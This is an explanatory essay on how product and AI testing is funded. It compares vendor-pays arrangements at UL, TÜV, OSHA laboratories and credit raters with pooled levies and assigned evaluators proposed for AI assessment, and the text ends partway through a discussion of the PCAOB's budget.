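# Vendor-pays funding and the independence of third-party testing

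## How testers are paid and where the conflict of interest arises

Third-party testing is the examination of a product by an organisation that neither makes nor buys it. Regulators, insurers, shops and households rely on it for products such as boilers, electrical goods, medical devices and building materials, since few of them could do the checking themselves. In most fields the manufacturer pays for the testing and usually picks the tester, so the tester's customer is the firm that stands to lose from a bad result. This arrangement is called vendor-pays. In credit rating it is called issuer-pays, because the borrower that issues a bond pays for the bond's rating.

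AI testing has the same problem. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) point out that many of the organisations that assess AI models are small, which makes them vulnerable to financial dependence on the companies whose models they evaluate. Older industries faced this problem long before AI and have tried several solutions.

### Testing, certification and accreditation

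According to UL Standards & Engagement, the building codes of nearly every US state require smoke alarms to be certified to a standard called UL 217. UL stands for Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body founded in 1894.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) sorts checks by who carries them out. When a manufacturer tests its own alarm, that is a first-party check. When a buyer does the testing, such as a hotel chain trying a few alarms before ordering ten thousand, it is a second-party check. In a third-party check, an independent body does the testing, such as a laboratory with no stake in making or buying alarms.

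Testing and certification are different jobs, though one organisation often does both. The International Organization for Standardization's *Conformity assessment* defines testing as determining one or more characteristics of a product, such as how much smoke sets off an alarm. Certification is an independent body's written assurance that the product meets specific requirements, in this case those of UL 217. A certifier has more to judge than a laboratory does, because the alarms sold in shops are not the ones that were tested. William Merrill, UL's founder, made this point in a 1914 speech to fire-protection engineers, reprinted in *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (Schulte, 2012), when he called testing a sample insufficient by itself. By then, 60 per cent of UL's work took place away from its own plant, much of it at about 1,000 factories where inspectors compared the goods coming off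 the line with the sample that had passed.

Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body that checks testers, that a laboratory or certifier is competent and impartial. ISO has standards for both accreditation bodies and testers, and ANSI's *ISO Management System vs Conformity Assessment Standards* says these standards cover competence, impartiality and consistent operation. Impartiality in this sense does not rule out payment by the manufacturer, and accredited laboratories are commonly vendor-pays laboratories.

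### Six decisions inside "who pays"

The question of who pays for a test combines six decisions that different people could make. The table compares the usual vendor-pays arrangement for a smoke alarm with one possible alternative.

| Decision | Usual answer under vendor-pays | One alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the money? | The alarm's manufacturer | All alarm makers, through a levy (a compulsory charge set by a rule) |
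| Who chooses the tester? | The manufacturer | An administrator, at random or by published rules |
| Who sets the fee? | The manufacturer and the laboratory, by negotiation | The administrator, at one rate for passes and failures |
| Who renews the contract? | The manufacturer | Nobody: the job ends and the administrator chooses afresh |
| Who sees the result? | The manufacturer and any certifier | A regulator or insurer as well, failures included |
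| Who can publish it? | The manufacturer | The laboratory or the administrator |

Under assignment, someone other than the tested firm selects the tester. The firm can still pay for the test. For example, a regulator could choose a laboratory at random and bill the manufacturer. But if an administrator assigns the laboratory for the first year and the manufacturer decides whether to keep it for the second, the laboratory has the same reason to please the manufacturer as if the manufacturer had chosen it originally.

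The last two rows deserve more attention. A buyer who sees only passes can't tell a strict laboratory from a lax one, or learn that an alarm first failed somewhere else. UL's early practice gave outsiders more information. An old committee report, reproduced in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 69* (2011), describes a $15 annual subscription that gave members about 1,500 cards a year, with criticisms of appliances that the engineers had examined but not approved.

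Even careful schemes for grading independence tend to merge some of these decisions. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 3 for audits of AI agents. Self-review scores 0, and review by a second team inside the same organisation scores 1. A separate organisation scores 2 if the audited firm engages and pays it, and 3 if a third party appoints and pays it. An auditor whose name a regulator draws from a hat, but whom the audited firm pays, fits neither of the top two grades. The paper's numerical model assumes that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds, an outside auditor paid by the audited firm reports 90%, and one paid by a third party reports all of them. Because these percentages are stated assumptions, the model can't show how much it matters who pays. Field evidence is better suited to that, though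 the best-known trial, on environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, changed several of the six decisions at once.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a laboratory finds that an alarm sounds slightly too late. It can report the failure or let the alarm through. The fee for this test is the same either way, so the laboratory's incentive depends on what happens next. Four quantities matter:

- *q*, the added chance of losing the client by reporting honestly
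- *V*, the value of that client's future business
- *p*, the chance that leniency is exposed
- *L*, the loss to the laboratory if it is (lawsuits, withdrawn accreditation, other clients leaving)

On average, honesty costs the laboratory *q* times *V*, and leniency costs it *p* times *L*. A lenient report pays when

*qV* > *pL*

Suppose, for illustration, that *q* is 0.4 and *V* is $2 million, so honesty has an expected cost of $800,000. If *p* is 0.02 and *L* is $30 million, leniency has an expected cost of $600,000, which makes it $200,000 cheaper. Back-checks, in which a second tester repeats part of the work to see whether the first reported truthfully, might double *p* to 0.04. The expected cost of leniency would then rise to $1.2 million, making honesty $400,000 cheaper. The two costs are equal when *p* is about 2.7%. No real laboratory could estimate its chance of exposure that precisely,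 which is one reason to expect both honest and lenient laboratories in the same market.

Assignment acts on the other side of the inequality, by lowering *q*. If the manufacturer has no say in who gets the next job, and the administrator ignores whether the last report was welcome, *q* falls towards zero. At *q* = 0.05 honesty costs only $100,000, and leniency stops paying once the chance of exposure passes a third of one per cent. The main attraction of assignment is that it makes weak detection good enough. But *q* will stay above zero if the manufacturer can pressure the administrator, or if the laboratory sells the same manufacturer something else. An administrator who gives in to such pressure is an example of capture, in which a tester or overseer comes to serve those it should be checking.

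Two qualifications apply. First, a laboratory can't lose more than it has, so a firm worth $10 million faces an *L* of at most $10 million however large the damage. In the example, that limit cuts the expected cost of leniency to $200,000, and higher penalties would not raise it. Second, *q* is not always positive, because some clients want to be told about problems. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), a book whose copyright UL held, describes a manufacturer who thought UL's visits to twelve of his plants were superfluous. UL's inspectors then found that none of his own inspectors was rejecting defective goods. Fixing the problems took three years, and the manufacturer came to value the visits as a check on his staff. The story is promotional, but the motive is believable, because a head office often knows less about its factories than it would like.

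### Conflicts that need no bribe

Brearley also tells of an actual gift, from a manufacturer whose device had finally passed and who gave four UL engineers a thousand-dollar watch each. They handed the watches to UL's president, who summoned the manufacturer and, after a stormy hour, sent him away with all four. Gifts like this are fairly easy to recognise and refuse, but conflicts of interest that come with legal income are harder to deal with.

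The most obvious source of conflict is repeat business, which the inequality already includes as *qV*. Koivula and Tlaie warn that assessors may come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. For a laboratory with one large client, *V* may make up most of the firm's value.

Selling advice to the same client increases *V* further. If the laboratory in the example also expects $3 million of design consulting from the alarm maker, which it would lose along with the testing work, *V* rises to $5 million and honesty costs the laboratory $2 million on average. Even the doubled chance of exposure is then too low to deter dishonesty; it would have to reach 6.7%. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books. They say the firm ignored signs of fraud to keep a valuable client.

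The hope of a future job with a vendor can give an individual tester a conflict of interest even when the laboratory's own incentives are sound. An engineer who would like to join the alarm maker in two years has a private *V*, his future salary, while most of *L* would fall on an employer he has by then left. Koivula and Tlaie add a version peculiar to young industries, in which assessors recruited from AI companies may still hold shares in those companies that they can't yet sell.

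All of these cases assume that the tester knows he is favoring the client. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and their colleagues have argued for decades that most of the trouble comes from testers who don't realize they are doing it. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, set out their case that financial auditors, whom companies hire, pay and can fire, are biased rather than corrupt. People discount facts that contradict the conclusion they want and too readily accept facts that support it, while believing themselves fair. Auditing makes this bias worse because the auditor knows the client, whereas the investors a lenient audit might hurt are what the article calls statistical victims.

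Bazerman, Loewenstein and Don Moore returned to the subject in 2002 with experimental evidence. In one simulated sale of a company, students playing the auditors consistently favoured their own side, even though the experimenters offered a reward for accuracy. According to James R. Martin's summary of the article, people fail to correct such bias even when they try, and very little ambiguity is enough to produce it. Disclosing the conflict may not help, because investors can't work out how much to discount a conflicted opinion, and an auditor who has disclosed a conflict may become more biased.

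The simulation used students rather than professional auditors, and whether a smoke alarm sounds is less open to interpretation than a balance sheet. But a laboratory still has to decide which samples to use, whether the alarm or the equipment caused a failed run, and whether to try again, and bias can affect each of those choices. When it does, the inequality is a weaker guide to the tester's behavior, because a larger *p* or *L* deters a tester who is weighing up a lenient report but does much less to deter one who sincerely thinks the report is fair. Assignment has an advantage here because it removes the tester's reason for wanting a particular result.

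### The boiler associations and Underwriters Laboratories

Germany's testing associations, now known as TÜV, began after a steam boiler exploded at a Mannheim brewery on 28 January 1865, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. An inspection could have caught the crack that caused the explosion. Officials in Prussia had been inspecting boilers regularly since 1856, but the Grand Duchy of Baden, which included Mannheim, had no inspections. According to Meile der Innovationen's *Technical Supervisory Association 1866*, 22 Baden entrepreneurs founded an association in January 1866 to inspect and insure boilers, including their own. Few others joined until 1868, when the Baden trade ministry called on all boiler operators to do so. Only then could the association afford its first engineer, Carl Isambert. He reported that some owners looked forward to his visits as a patient does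 to the doctor's.

Boiler owners in other regions copied the model. TÜV Rheinland, which descends from an association that textile manufacturers formed in 1872, counts 18 explosions among Germany's 60,000 boilers in 1879 and 14 among 140,000 twenty years later, a fall from 3 per 10,000 boilers to 1. These figures come from an interested party, and inspection can't explain the whole fall, because engineers also agreed common rules for materials and boiler design in the 1880s.

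These associations are often cited, rightly, as a success for industry-funded testing, but the boiler owners who paid for the inspections had an unusually strong interest in accurate results. The boilers stood on their own premises, so if an engineer missed a crack and a boiler exploded, the owner lost the boiler, the building and perhaps his workers. A smoke alarm manufacturer is less exposed to its own defects because the alarms go to strangers.

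Underwriters Laboratories (UL) began with backing from insurers, who had to pay for fire damage. Merrill, a young electrical engineer, came to Chicago in 1893 to inspect the wiring of the World's Fair for worried fire insurers. He opened his laboratory the next year with $350 of equipment and what UL Research Institutes' *Our History* calls modest support from two insurers' organisations. Brearley says approvingly that the insurance companies founded UL out of "pure self-interest", because they had billions of dollars in policies at stake and needed to know which products caught fire. From 1901 UL's charter allowed it to contract with manufacturers about recommending their goods to insurers, and in 1906 it began labelling products after factory inspections.

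Manufacturers' fees then replaced direct funding from insurers. Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history, dates the change to 1917, while Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.* (2018) puts it about a year earlier. The insurers' national board feared being drawn into lawsuits over UL's verdicts, and Merrill wanted UL free of what some outsiders saw as the insurers' agenda. UL therefore moved to vendor-pays funding partly to become independent of the insurers.

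Some of UL's rules limited the new conflict of interest. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and about half of the products submitted failed. That failure rate is reassuring, but it doesn't prove the tests were strict, because the quality of the products is unknown. UL's record on giving advice is more mixed. It took pride in not acting as a consulting engineer for failed products, but Brearley describes conferences before testing at which its engineers' criticisms helped manufacturers improve their designs. The four watches were given in thanks for a pass that followed changes the engineers had suggested.

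Insurers, who would have to pay for fires, kept influence over UL's test results even after manufacturers replaced them as its source of funding. Councils of outside experts, many of them prominent underwriters, still had to approve the engineers' findings before a product got its label, and a manager of the Hartford Fire Insurance Company chaired UL's board from 1921 to 1938.

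## The case for letting tested firms choose and pay

Defenders of vendor-pays usually concede that it creates a conflict of interest, but argue that the conflict is manageable and that the alternatives have problems too. Mandel (2020) offers one of the more candid defences in *Credit Rating Agencies*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. He calls issuer-pays "a pretty decent way of solving a difficult problem", that of certifying quality, and extends the argument from bonds to electrical goods.

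### Cost, capacity and trade secrets

Defenders argue that an alarm maker should pay to find out whether its alarms work, because it profits from them and creates the risk that they won't sound. The maker will pass some of the fee on to the people who buy its alarms, but the amount can be small. A $50,000 test spread over 500,000 alarms works out to ten cents per alarm. If taxes funded the test, people who never bought an alarm would also pay for it.

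Fees also let testing grow with the number of products. A government laboratory that faces twice as many alarms has to ask for a bigger budget or let the queue lengthen, while a private laboratory can use the new fees to hire staff. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, adopted the rule behind its Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory programme in 1988. According to OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995), the agency wanted to build on private testing and minimise its own long-term involvement. It recognised the first laboratory in 1989, and by January 2020 manufacturers could choose from 19, according to Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020).

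Competition gives these laboratories a reason to work quickly and to know the product well. Mandel thinks credit raters would lose that reason if someone else assigned their work, because an average rater would get as many jobs as a good one. But manufacturers may also value leniency, and laboratories can expand to meet that demand too.

Some tests need information that only the manufacturer has, such as the design of an unreleased product. A manufacturer will share this more readily with a laboratory it has chosen, under a contract it can enforce. Similarly, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, wants outside assessors of AI models to follow confidentiality agreements and receive only the minimum information they need.

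How much confidentiality matters depends on the product. *Certification and Market Transparency* (Stahl and Strausz, 2017) mentions Stiftung Warentest, a German consumer-testing organisation that used to order samples from producers. It found that the samples had been doctored and now buys them in shops. A tester can buy a smoke alarm that way, but not an unreleased product. Even then, the contract protects the design, and a laboratory assigned by a regulator could sign the same contract. The manufacturer may need a way to object to a particular tester, such as one that also works for a rival, but that is a much narrower right than choosing the tester.

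### Why users seldom pay

If the manufacturer's money is the source of the conflict, charging the people who rely on the result would remove it, but the free-rider problem can leave worthwhile tests unfunded. Suppose a test costs $50,000 and 100,000 households would each value the result at $2, or $200,000 in total. Once one household has the result, the others can copy it for nothing, so each waits for another to pay and nobody commissions the test. The manufacturer doesn't have this problem, because it gains when a good result spreads.

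Credit rating agencies moved from charging investors to charging issuers in the 1970s. Stahl and Strausz repeat the suggestion that this was partly because photocopiers made ratings easy to copy. Mandel sees the same difficulty at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites and charges technology platforms for its ratings. Microsoft pays, but he finds it unclear how many others do, given that the ratings are public.

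Mandel considers openness a merit of issuer-pays. Once the borrower has paid, the agency can publish its rating, and journalists, academics and the whole market can criticise it. Product testing benefits less from this, since the manufacturer usually controls publication.

Consumer magazines sell test results despite the free-rider problem, though several also receive donations or subsidies. The problem is a reason for manufacturers to fund testing, as is the argument that those who create a risk should bear its cost. But a levy on manufacturers would satisfy both arguments, and neither is a reason to let a manufacturer choose its own laboratory.

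### What buyers learn from a missing certificate

Stahl and Strausz make the less obvious argument that buyers learn more when sellers buy the certificates. Their model has one seller, one buyer and one certifier. The certifier announces a fee, then the seller learns whether its product is good or poor and names a price. Next, the seller (in one version of the model) or the buyer (in the other) decides whether to pay for a certificate. Finally, the buyer decides whether to buy the product.

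This example illustrates the mechanism with figures invented to meet the model's conditions. A hotel chain wants a batch of alarms, which is worth $100,000 to it if the alarms are good and $20,000 if they are poor. Four batches in ten are good. A good batch costs $55,000 to make and a poor one, for simplicity, costs nothing. Certifying a batch costs the certifier $5,000. Without certificates, the chain would pay at most $52,000 for a batch of unknown quality, which is less than a good batch costs to make, so makers of good alarms stay out of the market.

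Now suppose the alarm maker buys the certificate. If a batch is good, it pays the fee, proves the quality and charges $100,000. It has no reason to pay for testing a poor batch, because an honest certifier would only confirm that the batch is poor. The chain can therefore infer that an uncertified batch is poor, and it offers $20,000. This way the chain knows the quality of every batch, even though the certifier tests only the good ones.

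If the chain has to buy the certificate, it learns nothing from the fact that a batch is untested, since it made that decision itself. It can judge only by price, and makers of poor alarms can bluff by charging as much as makers of good ones. If the chain tested every expensive batch, nobody would bluff. But then testing would be a waste of money, so the chain would stop, and the bluffing would start again. The two sides settle into a pattern where some makers bluff and the chain tests some of the time.

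The certifier earns most when the chain is most uncertain about quality, and it sets its fee accordingly. In the example, its most profitable fee is $20,000. At that fee, makers of good batches ask $60,000, and so do two-thirds of the makers of poor ones, so a batch offered at $60,000 is equally likely to be good or poor. The chain tests two-thirds of the batches offered at that price and buys the rest untested.

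| | Alarm maker buys the certificate | Hotel chain buys the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier's fee | $45,000 | $20,000 |
| Batches tested | 40% | 53% |
| Batches the chain buys blind | None | 27% |
| Batches left unsold | None | 27% |
| Certifier's average profit per batch | $16,000 | $8,000 |
| Average gain to all three parties together | $28,000 | $22,000 |

The chain commissions more tests than the maker would have, but learns less. Because the certifier also earns more from sellers than from buyers, Stahl and Strausz conclude that certifiers will choose vendor-pays without a regulator pushing them towards it.

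All of this assumes that the certifier tells the truth. Stahl and Strausz call capture a primary concern but leave it out of their model. They note that the maker of a poor product would like to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the fee, and that a buyer might also offer a bribe, to get a worse report and a lower price. They conclude that credit rating agencies should switch to charging investors only if capture is significantly worse when issuers pay.

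There is good reason to think that letting sellers choose the certifier is worse than letting buyers choose. A seller can reward leniency without a bribe by hiring the same certifier again next year. When buyers choose, they control the repeat business, and they usually want to know what they are buying.

Now suppose the certifier is dishonest. Every maker of poor alarms applies, and the certifier passes a third of them. One certified batch in three is then poor, so the most the chain should pay for a certified batch falls from $100,000 to about $73,000. If the certifier passes everything, a certificate adds no information and the makers of good alarms leave the market again.

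Honesty is a more reasonable assumption in markets such as the car industry, where a part's defects show up in use and a certifier who cheats will probably be found out. Stahl and Strausz report that the supplier, rather than the car maker, requests tests of car modules in about 80% of cases, which fits their prediction.

The model also covers only voluntary certificates. Where the law requires every alarm to have one, a good manufacturer can't stand out by buying one, and the argument from missing certificates mostly no longer applies. The ranking can reverse if a subsidy to the certifier lets buyers pay less than the test costs.

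### Product safety laboratories in the United States

OSHA's programme is an example of regulated vendor-pays testing. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors whose products it tests, and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. As with accreditation, this doesn't rule out fees from manufacturers. OSHA explained in its 1995 notice that the organisation that analyses the results and makes the decision must be financially independent, with no economic affiliation to the manufacturer.

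That definition allows manufacturers to do some of the testing. A laboratory can accept a manufacturer's own data after watching the tests and repeating them at the laboratory's facility for a set period. It must then evaluate the manufacturer's site every year and back-check the results by retesting random samples. OSHA doesn't allow this practice for equipment used in hazardous locations, where many tests involve subjective analysis, and it never lets manufacturers certify their own products.

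OSHA scrutinizes who owns the laboratories it recognizes. Curtis-Straus, a Massachusetts laboratory, became part of the Bureau Veritas group in 2005. OSHA (2011) traced its ownership to Wendel, an investment company that held 58% of the laboratory through intermediaries and about 11% of Legrand, which makes electrical equipment. OSHA (2014) eventually renewed the laboratory's recognition on conditions meant to secure its independence. In 2007 OSHA had proposed refusing renewal to another laboratory, Electro-Test, because it did not consider the laboratory independent.

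After certifying a product, a laboratory must inspect production at the factory and check in the field that manufacturers are using its mark properly. FM Approvals' *OSHA mandates unannounced audits* (2020) reports that an OSHA directive of October 2019 now requires laboratories to make their surveillance visits without warning the manufacturer. Surprise matters because a factory that knows the date can prepare. But the same laboratory granted the certificate, and if it was lenient then, it has little reason to expose its own mistake.

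OSHA checks the laboratories. It recognises each one for five years at a time, audits its sites and charges it the full cost, using a published formula based on staff hours and travel. Laboratories pay in advance, and OSHA moves to revoke the recognition of any that refuse. Although manufacturers pay the laboratories under vendor-pays, the fee laboratories pay OSHA is close to a levy, because they can't negotiate it or choose a more lenient regulator.

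The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees household goods. A 2008 law requires manufacturers and importers of children's products to have them tested by a third-party laboratory, normally one that the manufacturer doesn't own, manage or control. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* sets out an exception for "firewalled" laboratories, which belong to the manufacturer. The CPSC must find that a firewalled laboratory would protect consumers at least as well as an independent one. The laboratory must have procedures to shield its results from the parent company, to notify the CPSC immediately of any attempt to hide or influence them, and to allow allegations to be reported to the CPSC confidentially. In 2010 the CPSC recognised four of these laboratories.

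Commissioner Nord (2013), in *Statement on the Commission's vote to approve a final rule*, generally supported the detailed regulations but thought their test for whether a manufacturer controls a laboratory was too strict. The Commission is also wary of state control. Special conditions apply to a laboratory if a government owns as little as 1% of it. One condition is that manufacturers should, where practicable, be free to choose a laboratory that their government doesn't own, which protects them from a state that might favour its own laboratory.

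Mandel thinks vendor-pays funding works well in product safety, but he gives no failure rates, and strict rules are not evidence of good results. Accredited certifiers have failed badly in other fields, including medical devices and building products.

### The usual safeguards

Two international standards contain the basic impartiality rules. ISO/IEC 17025, as the CPSC describes it, requires testing laboratories to have arrangements that keep their managers and staff free from commercial and financial pressures that might affect their work. ISO/IEC 17065 bars product certifiers from making the products they certify or consulting for their clients, and it requires someone who took no part in the evaluation to make the final decision.

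Other common safeguards are fees that don't depend on the result and changing the tester after a fixed term (rotation). The table matches each safeguard to the six decisions that make up "who pays".

| Safeguard | Decision it touches | What the manufacturer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality rules for the tester's staff and management | None of the six; they govern the tester's own conduct | Choice, payment and renewal |
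| Fee that doesn't depend on the result | Who sets the fee: the parties can't agree a bonus for a pass | Who earns the next fee |
| Ban on consulting for the same client | Who supplies the money: the client can't add a second stream of income | The testing income |
| Rotation | Who renews the contract: nobody can, after the fixed term | Who comes next |
| Duty to report pressure to a regulator | Who sees the result: the regulator learns of attempts to change it | The choice of laboratory |

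None of these safeguards changes who chooses the tester, but the consulting ban reduces *V*, the value of the client's future business. A flat fee removes the most direct reward for a pass without changing *V*.

Flat fees also don't fit the theory well. In Stahl and Strausz's model, when products come in many quality levels, certificates are generally fully informative only if the fee varies with the quality certified. They discuss a 1999 model by Alessandro Lizzeri in which a monopoly certifier charges a single fee and earns the most by issuing certificates that reveal nothing. A pass-or-fail test against a published standard largely avoids this problem, because the certifier can't redesign the certificate to its own advantage.

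Rotation is, in theory, the most powerful of the five. A laboratory in its last permitted year has no renewal to lose, so *V* should be close to zero. *V* stays higher if the laboratory can return after a break, or if other manufacturers hear that it is easy to work with. But each new laboratory has to learn the product from scratch.

### Shopping for a lenient laboratory

A manufacturer with 19 laboratories to choose from can look for the most lenient one. Mandel answers the same objection in credit rating, where borrowers might hire whichever agency offers the best rating. He says studies have found less of this than one might expect, because most investors want ratings from several agencies and a borrower gains little by getting a good rating from just one.

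Mandel admits that shopping shows up among securities with a single rating. He cites research finding that, below the top AAA grade, mortgage-backed securities with one rating lost much more than those with several. But he also cites a 2019 study in which investors recognized inflated ratings and demanded higher yields. Borrowers who shop for leniency therefore pay more interest, so he regards the bias as partly self-correcting.

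This reply depends on buyers who can spot a weak rating. By Mandel's figures, American households and nonprofits directly hold less than 7% of corporate bonds, and most buyers are financial institutions that do their own analysis. A household buying a smoke alarm sees only the mark of the laboratory that passed it. Retailers can help, and Mandel notes that many large ones refuse products without UL's certification even where no law requires it. In workplaces, however, OSHA accepts the mark of any laboratory it recognises for the product. Published test standards limit how lenient a laboratory can be, but a manufacturer faces no legal disadvantage for choosing the most lenient one.

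Mandel's other reply is that certifiers have reputations to protect. Sellers won't pay for a certificate that buyers don't trust, so a certifier that earns high fees has a lot to lose from a scandal. He adds that the fees must be large enough to make a reputation worth protecting. In the earlier inequality, he is claiming that *L*, the loss from exposure, is large.

That is most plausible for a laboratory with many small clients. If a laboratory has 200 equal clients, all of whom would leave after a scandal, being lenient to keep one puts the other 199 at risk. With *q* at 0.4, leniency becomes unprofitable once the chance of exposure passes 0.2%. With only five equal clients, the chance of exposure would have to pass 10%. Reputation is therefore a much weaker safeguard in an industry with few firms to test.

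## The case for a pooled levy and assigned testers

Supporters of pooled funding accept the vendor-pays argument that firms whose products create a risk should pay to have them checked, but they would not let a firm choose its tester or negotiate the fee.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) apply this position to AI in detail in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. Recent US bills and laws use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for an approved outside assessor of AI systems. Drawing on Steven Shavell's 1983 analysis of safety regulation, Kalkar and colleagues argue that companies know more than anyone else about the risks they create, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. Making companies pay for evaluations addresses this underspending, while taking away their choice of evaluator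 addresses the separate problem of evaluators' dependence on repeat business.

### Following one fee through the system

Suppose an AI developer plans to release a new model next spring. The example below uses invented prices to show how the developer's money would move through the system designed by Kalkar and colleagues.

The law requires the developer to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee depends on the expected workload, including how many model families the developer has, how much they will change and how much access the evaluators will need. A sliding scale keeps the fee proportionate for smaller firms. This developer owes $3 million. A publicly accountable body approves the fund's total budget and its fees. An independent auditor checks the accounts every year and publishes the results.

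The $3 million goes to a fund administrator. The administrator sits within the body that approves and reviews IVOs, but it has its own governance, and neither AI companies nor IVOs help run it. It doesn't see the evaluation results, because Kalkar and colleagues worry that seeing them could affect its impartiality. The administrator divides the fund's money among five accounts.

| Account | What it pays for |
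|---|---|
| Core verification | Planned evaluations and monitoring |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, responses to incidents and reviews of disputed findings |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Time-limited grants for training, proficiency tests and methods that others can reuse |
| Public reporting | Compiling and publishing findings from many evaluations |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, financial audits, appeals and performance reviews |

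The protected reserve is the most important of these for independence because neither the companies nor the original evaluators can veto its use, even when a back-check might embarrass them.

Next, IVOs bid for the job by submitting an evaluation plan. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms and must disclose conflicts of interest, judges the plans on technical quality, security, expertise and staffing. It compares prices only among the plans that pass. Suppose three IVOs bid $600,000, $1.1 million and $1.3 million, and the lowest bidder has nobody who can test for cyberattack capabilities. The committee rejects that bid and chooses between the other two by competition or rotation. The developer can object that an IVO has a documented conflict or lacks a necessary skill, but it can't ask for the IVO it prefers.

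The winner receives its $1.1 million in stages, for example after it finishes collecting data, delivers evidence that others can inspect and submits its final assessment. It is paid only if it used certified evaluators and either followed its plan or justified any changes. It earns no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more failures.

The body that approves IVOs may later review their work. It examines a random sample of evaluations, along with any that have serious consequences or draw credible complaints. If an evaluation's conclusions lack support, the IVO has to repeat the analysis or do more testing at its own expense. An IVO with serious or repeated failings gets no new assignments and may lose its approval. The allocation committee also considers these reviews when it awards future work.

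That last rule makes the design more ambitious than random assignment, which removes the tester's reason to please the developer but doesn't reward good work. Under this rule, the IVO's future business depends on people who judge the quality of its work. If they can recognise leniency, the hope of repeat business gives the IVO a reason to be strict.

They probably could not do so today. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that many AI evaluation methods have not yet been validated, and that the institutions needed to certify evaluators don't exist. A reviewer can check that an IVO followed its plan, but that won't reveal much if nobody knows whether the planned test detects the danger.

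### A fund based on capital spending

The AI Assessment Fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed in 2025 is simpler. AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. An independent non-profit would run it, partly to reduce the antitrust concerns that arise when competitors pool their money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the first round of funding by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund, and philanthropists could also contribute.

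This is a pooled fund but not yet a levy, because the proposal includes no law requiring companies to pay. It also gives industry more say than Kalkar and colleagues do. Companies and civil society would both give input to the non-profit and help set the requirements for assessors, whereas Kalkar and colleagues let companies give technical advice but not vote on awards.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI development. They estimate this spending at $19 billion to $100 billion for the leading companies, which would make the contribution about $10 million to $50 million. They say this is comparable to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500.

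Spending has since risen above that range. *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (Fortune, 2026) gives a figure that, at 0.05%, would mean a contribution of $110 million from Amazon alone. Tom's Hardware (2026) put the combined plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. At the same rate, the four would contribute about $362.5 million a year.

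The four would owe at most these amounts, because the proposed contribution applies only to spending on general-purpose AI development. Amazon's spending total also covers warehouses, and data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers. If a quarter of that spending counted, Amazon would owe $27.5 million. A company would have good reason to argue that a smaller share counted, and the administrator would need access to its accounts to check.

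A levy based on capital spending can also miss the developers that matter most. Some AI developers rent much of their computing power, and rent is an operating cost. A developer could train a leading model and owe little, because the data centre would count towards its landlord's capital spending. Adding computing rent to the formula would fix this, as long as the fund didn't charge both companies for the same data centre. The workload-based fee that Kalkar and colleagues prefer avoids the problem, but leaves more to negotiate.

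### Who controls the fund?

The main objection to both designs is that they move the dependence instead of removing it. A tester no longer has to please the firm, but the fund's managers have to please whoever controls its income. If that person or body answers to the industry, a pooled fund could be as lenient as a laboratory with one big client, and harder to avoid.

Levies already fund the US audit overseer, American drug reviews and the EU's supervision of large online platforms.

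| Levy | Who sets it | Who can cut or change it | Who picks the outside testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US audit overseer | The overseer, with approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The SEC every year; Congress at any time | Companies choose their own auditors |
| US drug reviews | Congress, after talks between the regulator and industry | Congress, at least every five years | Drug companies choose who runs their trials |
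| EU platform supervision | The European Commission, within limits set by law | The Commission, EU lawmakers and the courts | Platforms choose their own auditors |

As the last column shows, none of these levies pays for assigned testers. They fund public or quasi-public overseers, while vendors still pay for the testing itself. The levies are therefore evidence about how a compulsory fund survives politically, but they provide little evidence about whether assigning testers improves testing. The trial in Gujarat, which paid assigned auditors from a central pool, provides more direct evidence on that question.

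### The US audit overseer

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. They treat this reform as separate from finding payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

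Public companies and broker-dealers pay for the PCAOB through a compulsory "accounting support fee". According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the fee can't exceed the PCAOB's recoverable expenses, and the SEC must approve both the fee and the budget every year. For 2026, the PCAOB submitted a preliminary budget, received a "passback" letter from the SEC in November 2025 and adopted its final budget in December. The SEC approved it in January.

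This protects the PCAOB well against any single company, because a company that dislikes an inspection can't withhold its fee. It protects the PCAOB much less against the SEC. Paul Atkins objected to the PCAOB's salaries as an SEC commissioner in 2007. In July 2025, as the SEC's chairman, he announced that he expected the budget review to include board pay. *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Ho, 2025) reports that the board voted unanimously that December to cut its chair's pay by 52%, from $672,676 to about $323,000, and other members' pay by 42%. The board also expected to reduce its staff from 864 to 817 over the following year.

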